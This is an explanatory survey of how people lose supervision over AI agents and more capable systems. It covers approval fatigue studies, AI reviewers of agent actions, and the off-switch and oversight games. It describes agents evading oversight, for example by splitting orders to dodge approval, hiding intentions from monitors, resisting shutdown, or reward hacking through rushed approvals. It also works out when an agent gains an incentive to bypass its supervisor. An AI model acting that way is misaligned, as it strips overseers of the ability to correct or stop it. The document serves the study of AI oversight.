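# Loss of human supervision over superintelligent AI and over groups of AI agents that set their own goals

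## What human supervision of an AI system is, and how it can be lost

Human supervision of an AI system means that people set the system's goal, see what it does, judge whether that is acceptable, and can correct or stop it. Legislators often call this "human oversight". People have worried about losing it since the early days of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

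AI agents have made loss of supervision a practical worry. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools (a web browser, a code editor, a payment account) towards a goal, without a person spelling out each step. Its autonomy is the range of decisions it makes and carries out without human approval. Autonomy is distinct from ability. A fairly crude system can have a great deal of autonomy, and a brilliant one has almost none if a person must approve everything it does. A superintelligence is an AI system whose ability far exceeds that of the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People can lose supervision over a highly autonomous system or a superintelligent one, for different reasons.

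### Supervision as a loop

Supervision is a cycle of four steps. A person sets a goal, observes what the system does, judges it, and intervenes where something is wrong. The person then observes again to see whether the intervention worked.

Suppose a chain of bakeries hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices. A purchasing manager supervises it.

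The company loses direction over its own purchasing if the manager sets the goal badly or cannot change it later. With a badly set goal, the rest of the loop can work perfectly and still produce the wrong result. For example, if the agent is told to keep the shops stocked at the lowest cost, it may buy cheap flour that makes poor bread, while every report shows the target met. The manager may be unable to change the goal if, for instance, the agent's instructions are part of a contract with a software vendor.

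A failure of observation is harder to notice. The manager's dashboard shows spending and stock, which both look fine, but it does not show that the agent has moved nine tenths of the orders to a single mill. The manager can still judge the agent's work and intervene at any moment, but must do so without knowing about this important change.

Judgement can fail even when the manager sees everything. The agent proposes a three-year contract with a price formula tied to wheat futures and attaches forty pages of analysis. The manager, who has one afternoon to review it and no training in commodity markets, approves the contract. The company has lost the ability to tell a good decision from a bad one, and the manager's signature hides this loss.

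Finally, the manager may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to do anything about it. The flour may already be on the lorry, the contract may be binding, or the only colleague who can suspend the agent's payment account may be on holiday. The speed of the loop matters as much as whether each step exists. A manager who reviews orders every Friday can supervise an agent fairly well if it buys once a week, but hardly at all if it buys every minute.

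With a human in the loop, a person must approve or review the system's actions while it runs. For example, the manager might sign each order above a certain sum. The manager could instead set a budget and a list of permitted suppliers, then check the results once a month. This is still supervision, but the agent has more autonomy and people take longer to notice mistakes.

### The conditions for being in control

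The loop describes what a supervisor does, but not whether doing it amounts to being in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the loss of control never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because no action makes winning reliable.

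Their definition distinguishes the entity that sets a goal (a person, firm or government) from the system it uses to reach that goal. They derive four conditions from this definition.

The entity must be able to set goals and change them. Goals form a hierarchy, with broad aims at the top and operational ones below, and some of the lower ones will always fail. An entity that cannot replace a failed goal has lost control, even if all its machinery works.

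The system must have a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. With goal-setting added, this is the bakery's four-step loop. Chin and colleagues take the loop from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of regulation in machines and organisms. They also take from it the demanding requirement that whoever decides must have a good model of the thing being regulated, because otherwise they can only guess at the effects of an intervention.

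The system must also have enough variety of response, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system that cannot warm a room in a blizzard lacks it, and so does one with a powerful boiler and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Only the variety a system actually uses counts, so a boiler set never to run at full power is effectively a weak boiler. Similarly, a manager who can only approve an order or shut down all purchasing has too few responses for an agent that can go wrong in many ways.

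The last condition is that the goals of the parts agree closely enough with the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant if neither affects the other. A delivery firm, for example, needs its drivers to want to arrive on time but doesn't need them to care about its market share. When the part is an AI system, researchers use "misalignment" to mean that the system's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intended.

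There is a trade-off between an agent's variety, meaning the range of actions open to it, and its alignment. A driver who is free to choose any route can get around a closed road but can also take the afternoon off, and strict rules prevent both. Much of the difficulty of supervising agents comes from this trade-off, because people give agents autonomy precisely so that they can deal with situations nobody foresaw.

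Chin and colleagues also express the relation between goals and systems in symbols. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably reach it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if it has access to some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". Control is therefore defined separately for each goal, so the bakery may be in control of what it spends but not of whom it depends on. A "yes" means that the system has a high chance of success, not that success is certain, and Chin and colleagues hold that absolute control is impossible for anyone.

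### Losing control to systems that are not very clever

Control in this sense means that people get what they set out to get. Commanding the machine is one way to do that, and is sometimes necessary. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that can no longer work reliably because people have swamped them with fake evidence made with AI. They also cite the Air Canada chatbot that granted discounts against company policy, and software in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud. None of these systems was close to superintelligence. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below that level can cause individuals and groups to lose varying degrees of control, and that this has been possible for a long time.

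The argument is sound given its definition of loss of control, but the conclusion depends heavily on that definition. If every failure to reach a goal reliably counts as some loss of control, then loss of control is common, and the term covers both a mistaken discount and the end of human government. Chin and colleagues deal with this by asking each time who has lost control and at what level, so an airline can lose control of one refund policy and still control its fleet.

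Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Using that definition, they wrote in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. This is compatible with Chin and colleagues' statement in July that the potential for it already existed. Here, loss of control means a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Such a state is worse than an isolated error but not necessarily permanent.

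### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is active when the system itself undermines control, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown, and passive when people let control lapse. Bengio and colleagues attribute the passive form to broad adoption, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society.

In the bakery, the loss of supervision is active if the agent splits a large order into small ones so that none needs the manager's signature. It is passive if the manager stops reading the orders because the last two hundred were fine. The two can look alike from outside because purchases go unreviewed in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better-staffed purchasing office would fix the manager's lapse but might do little about an agent that works around whatever check it meets.

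Bengio and colleagues focus on the active form, which they say requires three things. The system must have sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, and evading monitors. It must have a propensity to use them harmfully, whether because it is misaligned or because somebody instructed it to. And people must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do harm. They define the capabilities only by observable behaviour, so "deception" means producing false beliefs in others and implies nothing about consciousness. Experts disagree about all three factors, and so about the risk. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

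The passive form needs none of this. A harmless, obedient and mediocre system will do, provided that people lean on it.

### Three kinds of self-set goal

The claim that AI systems "set their own goals" can mean three different things. Many people who fear a loss of control make this claim and many who doubt such a loss deny it, and both are often right, depending on which meaning they use.

A *chosen subgoal* is an intermediate aim that an agent picks for itself to complete an assigned task. The bakery's agent, told to keep the shops stocked, decides to find a second supplier of yeast. An *adopted goal* is an aim that an agent takes from other agents rather than from a person. For example, one branch's purchasing agent messages those at other branches to propose stockpiling butter, and they begin to do so. An *independent final goal* is an aim that an agent pursues as an end in itself and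 that does not come from any human instruction. An example would be the bakery's agent continuing to accumulate warehouse space although nothing in its task called for any.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals", which may be subgoals of goals that humans provided. The definition therefore includes agents that set only subgoals, such as the yeast-seeking agent. Bengio reserves "fully autonomous" for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, and calls that the most dangerous case.

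Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the subgoals an agent chooses with final goals it sets independently. Evidence of chosen subgoals is everywhere because an agent must form them to be useful. This evidence doesn't prove that an agent has independent final goals, though an alarmed reader may take it as proof. A sceptic may correctly point out that the agent was only pursuing its assigned task, but wrongly conclude that there was nothing to fear. Most of Bengio's examples of catastrophe require only chosen subgoals. For example, an AI given a harmless task decides that it needs more computing power and takes over much of the planet to get it. The same confusion largely explains the argument over whether the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 had "gone rogue".

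In principle, these kinds of goal can be told apart by what would end them. A chosen subgoal loses its purpose when the assigned task is cancelled. An adopted goal may survive the cancellation for as long as other agents keep passing it on, and an independent final goal would persist even if the task were cancelled and no other agent passed it on. In practice, behaviour seldom shows which kind of goal an agent has, because an agent that resists being switched off in order to finish its task acts, for the moment, just like one whose final goal is to keep running. The distinction still matters to a supervisor because each kind calls for a different response. The obvious response to a bad subgoal is to give clearer instructions and narrower permissions. An adopted goal calls for monitoring what agents send one another, and an independent final goal would call the system's training into question.

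### How much autonomy AI systems have by December 2026

AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this by a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week. In September, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents took about 88 hours to solve a Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down (Live Science, *'Why would you ruin your career?'*).

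These feats have made outdated the view Bengio and colleagues held in February, that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. But people still set the goal and intervened several times in the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working "largely autonomously", while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit the company's own account. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used an AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups.

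The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or eight to nine every second. OpenAI states that it kept monitoring in place throughout, but no person could have read the messages as they were sent. The proof could be checked without reading them, because an AI model translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task with no automatic check, and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

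In everyday research at OpenAI, agents are completing a larger share of tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

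## How people stop supervising while still nominally in charge

Passive loss of control can happen without anyone deciding to give up supervision. The bakery's purchasing manager can keep the title, the dashboard and the power to refuse an order while losing the ability to supervise well. This tends to happen in steps. The agent produces more than a person can read, approving its work becomes routine, and the person's attention and skill fade. When something goes wrong, the person cannot step in effectively.

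### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this decline in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But automation makes taking over harder. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may handle it like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time. A takeover also usually means that something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running.

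Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

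Later researchers named parts of this problem. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, can affect a supervisor's first decision. *Approval fatigue* develops with repetition, when a system asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Situation awareness* means perceiving and understanding what is going on, such as what an agent has already changed and what it is about to do. A supervisor who has lost it must rebuild it before intervening.

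Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, in a harsher form. People using an agent must approve its steps and foresee their consequences while finishing their own work. Plans, commands and files arrive faster than anyone can read them, and often there is no single correct answer to check them against. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising wears away the abilities it requires. They add that rules requiring human oversight barely address whether people can realistically provide it at each decision.

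### More actions than anyone can review

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour that matter enough to check, such as sending a message or changing a file. That makes 3,000 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, reviewing them all would take 25 people working without a pause, or one for every two agents. A single supervisor would have 1.2 seconds per action.

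Companies can cut the load by checking only actions that cross a boundary. OpenAI's coding agents act freely inside a "sandbox", a closed-off area, and need approval to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed approval and an AI reviewer refused seven. At the same rates, the 50 agents would make 216 requests an hour, which would still take a person 1.8 hours to review. Only about two of those requests would deserve refusal, or roughly one for every hundred acceptable ones. Bainbridge's watchers failed under similar conditions.

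The company could instead review a random sample. One person can check 120 actions an hour, or 4% of the total. Suppose the agents share a fault that spoils 1% of their actions, or 30 an hour. The sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one spoiled action in the first hour, and is almost certain to include one within a working day. Sampling is therefore a good way to find recurring faults and estimate how common they are.

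This sampling is a poor way to catch a single disastrous action, because the reviewer has only a 4% chance of checking it and may do so only after the damage is done. Some harm also comes from steps that look innocent separately, such as copying customer records into a folder and later making the folder public. The chance of sampling both steps is about 0.16%. If the reviewer spent those 120 checks on the 216 boundary-crossing requests, the chance of seeing a single harmful request among them would rise to 56%, but harmful actions inside the sandbox would go unseen.

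*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents outpace their reviewers "oversight saturation", and warns that it can be reached long before any failure reveals it. The arithmetic above is also too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one.

### Approval becomes routine

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped checking, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one permission prompt, partway through a coding session, that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal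 rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad, because it was replacing manual approval with an AI reviewer. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who clicked through 50 prompts may already have been hastier than the others.

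Many users skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave agents more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to make a sensible decision. A prompt may show a short command that looks routine without showing what it will do.

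Reviewing code carefully does not seem to prevent developers from approving an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review cannot replace reviewing actions, because an agent's actions can do damage that never shows up in the code.

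Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These findings rely on self-reports from volunteers and cannot show causation, but they are some evidence against the idea that warning people about the risks will be enough.

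People without a software background have similar trouble. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they still allowed about 40% of the seven in a session of about 11 minutes.

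### Evidence that users stay alert

People may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do so as fast as agents improve. They also argue that the tasks differ, because a person evaluates the results a search engine returns but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen.

Some data on real use support the optimistic view that people keep supervising agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes an analysis of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that accepted code changes from agents. The share of these projects that merged all such changes without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

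More review does not necessarily mean more human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that 71% of agents' proposed changes received a review, but AI agents alone carried out 58% of those reviews and people alone only 8%. People also seem to focus mainly on whether they are getting what they asked for. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

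### Attention and skill decay

Mitchell and colleagues draw heavily on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft. (Passi co-wrote both papers.) The developers rarely watched their agents at work. They mostly reviewed the finished code, using shortcuts such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code which passed its tests was correct. Because they had not written the code, they understood it only superficially. One spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. Another found that correcting an agent that had gone wrong did not work, so the only option was to stop it and start again. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, cannot show how common such problems are, but they give examples of developers losing situation awareness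 in ordinary work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested attention directly. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a silent error that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants still missed 43 of 71 silent errors, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

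A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If the pattern holds more widely, one correct result from an agent may be enough to undo the added alertness.

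Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill helped. Beginners caught about 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Using AI can, however, get in the way of acquiring skill. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who used AI help on unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later skills test. Those who delegated the whole task to the AI learned least. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 64% named loss of skill as a problem, although 90% said they always or often verified AI-written code.

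The evidence that AI help stops people from learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed reduced brain connectivity, but that is far from showing that they would be worse supervisors. Bainbridge foresaw a slower danger. The first supervisors of an automated plant had once run it by hand, but later generations would not have their skills.

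### Poor approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. AI companies commonly train their models on human feedback, and often judge their agents by signals such as how rarely users reject the agents' work. If a tired person approves a plan without reading it, the approval may count as a success. Training could then favour output that gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People would then check such output even less carefully. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

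Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility but do not measure it. Its first link is plausible. If people approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, an approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they likewise warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Whether the loop occurs depends on how companies use approvals, which they could audit before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing for the loop directly by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

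### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately add friction. A user might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Friction also takes time, so it is practical only for a small number of important decisions. If it doubled the review time in the example above to one minute per action, full review would take 50 person-hours for every hour of running.

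It is therefore important to ask people fewer and better questions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing all its changes together. Two findings fit this idea, though neither tests it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Claude Code users, as noted, reject plans far more often than single actions.

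Yan's participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who decided every case. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other participants.

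Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. But a little less trust may do no harm when agents make real mistakes. Feedback on errors seems to help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the next three, and the share of silent errors they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise.

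Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to do the underlying work regularly without AI so that they keep their skills. Bainbridge similarly recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Skilled programmers had an advantage in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which makes this advice sensible but does not show how much practice is enough. The case for breaks, shifts and rotating people between tasks is also indirect. It rests on the decline of attention over time, and neither Anthropic nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether rest would restore it. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that reward quick approval, and bar people from granting approvals they benefit from. These two measures have the advantage of not depending on the supervisor's alertness.

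### Handing routine checks to AI reviewers

AI companies have increasingly responded to approval fatigue by having a second AI system handle approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic made an AI reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Trębacz and colleagues report that coding sessions with OpenAI's reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In tests on artificial cases, that reviewer refused 90% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task.

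These are the companies' own figures, and Yan's experiment gives a less favorable comparison. One group of participants had an AI reviewer that passed all seven unwanted actions to them for a decision, but the participants approved 46% of those actions. They blocked slightly fewer than the people who decided every case themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks for anything that requires no judgement, so the dispute is over how much else to automate. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers delegate review more than any other part of supervision, but keep some points for human inspection because, as some of them said, "agents and humans catch different types of errors". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents, finds that users may also have little say over how the AI reviewer decides. OpenAI set its AI code reviewer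 to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss somewhat more problems, because engineers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer comes with no guarantees and does not defend against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. This raises the wider question of whether a weaker checker can judge a stronger system.

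AI review also changes the job people still have. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 3 of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. At that rate, the supervisor of 50 agents would get about one question an hour. The workload would be easy, but each question would be about work the supervisor had not been following, and often the AI systems could not have settled it themselves. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in operator training.

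## Supervising a system more capable than its supervisors

More staff and better training might help the bakery's purchasing manager keep up with a mediocre agent, but they would help less if the agent understood the flour market better than anyone the bakery could hire. Theorists have asked whether such an agent would have any reason to let a less capable person overrule it, and whether that person could still tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

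### The off-switch game

A machine built to maximise some objective has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction. Nate Soares and colleagues gave a fuller definition in 2015, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. A corrigible system tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break. At best, Soares and colleagues could make a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

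In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for a robot to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot moves first. It can carry out an action without permission, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action's value to the human is *U*, which may be negative, and shutdown is worth zero. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is unsure what *U* is.

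Suppose the bakery's agent is considering a bulk order of flour. It estimates a 0.9 probability that the order is worth +10 to the bakery and a 0.1 probability that it is worth −20. Placing the order without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A manager who always judged correctly would approve the good order and block the bad one, so waiting for the manager's decision has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The agent does better by waiting, even though it is 90% sure that the order is good.

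Letting a perfectly rational human decide has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)], which is always at least as large as max(E[*U*], 0), the best the robot can do alone. The human can pick the better option in each case, while the robot must pick one option to cover every case. Letting the human decide is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

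This works only if the human's choice carries information about *U*. If the robot treated shutdown as a random event, waiting would never be better than the better of its other two options.

### Why the reason to defer can disappear

Now suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of order it is. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. This beats acting alone only if *e* is below 2/11, about 18%. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 7.9, so the agent should still wait. At 20%, it is worth 6.8, so the agent should act without asking.

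The surer the agent is that the order is good, the more accurate the manager has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the agent puts a 1% probability on the order being bad, waiting is worthwhile only if the manager errs less than about 2% of the time. At 0.1%, the limit is about 0.2%. If the agent is certain that the order is good, any chance that the manager will err is a reason not to wait.

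The type of error the manager makes also matters. If the manager blocks every bad order but also refuses a quarter of the good ones, waiting for approval is worth 6.75, less than the 7 from acting alone, so the agent has a reason to bypass the manager. If a tired manager approves everything, waiting is also worth 7. The agent then has no reason to avoid asking, but asking doesn't stop any bad orders.

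Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is σ²*R* − |μ|*C*, where *R* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's real value. It shrinks when the robot expects the action to be clearly good or clearly bad.

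A robot sometimes should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that a machine will be wrongly confident, or will mistakenly treat its adult supervisor like the toddler. Making every machine very unsure would not solve this, because a machine with too little confidence in its own judgement is of little use. In their simulations, usefulness fell more steeply with uncertainty when the robot had more actions to choose from, which would make it harder to supervise agents that can do many things.

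### Objections to the off-switch game

The robot in the game is uncertain about what the human values, which is the right thing to be uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which programmers set up this uncertainty incorrectly and the robot loses its incentive to obey shutdown commands. For instance, the bakery's programmers might leave bread quality off the list of things the manager could care about. If the manager then refuses an order of cheap flour, the agent can only interpret the refusal as a mistake. Carey wants systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, so that safety does not depend on programmers getting a whole model of human values right.

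The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot that knows things the human does not. Even a robot that shares the human's aims can then have a reason to resist shutdown, since it may expect the human to decide on incomplete information. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine that is learning a person's values will obey shutdown requests under four conditions, including that it knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

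This objection seems to me the most serious for highly capable systems, because they will usually know a great deal that their supervisors don't.

An AI purchasing agent that has read every supplier's accounts will often disagree with a manager who has read none, and the agent will often be right. The manager's refusal to approve a purchase is then weaker evidence that the agent is wrong, at the stage when a mistaken agent could do the most damage.

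Later work has relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, as the 18% limit in the bakery example illustrates.

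Others look for deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate objectives instead of a single uncertain one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training a system by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Such training may be closer to how companies build today's language models, which nobody programs with an explicit probability distribution over human values. Experiments on how models respond to shutdown are therefore better evidence about current systems than the game is.

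### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision, but a purchasing agent makes thousands and the manager cannot review them all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to a long series of decisions. It leaves an existing agent unchanged and adds a layer that learns when to involve a person. At each step the agent proposes an action. The layer then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. In the other three cases the proposed action goes ahead.

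The human therefore cannot override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an AI ask when forcing it to stop is impractical or impossible.

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the AI does not harm the human. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. The human's payoff is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the AI does. Second, the "ask-burden" assumption requires that this remainder does not fall when the AI plays instead of asking, so the human gets no benefit from the AI's questions beyond what the potential already includes.

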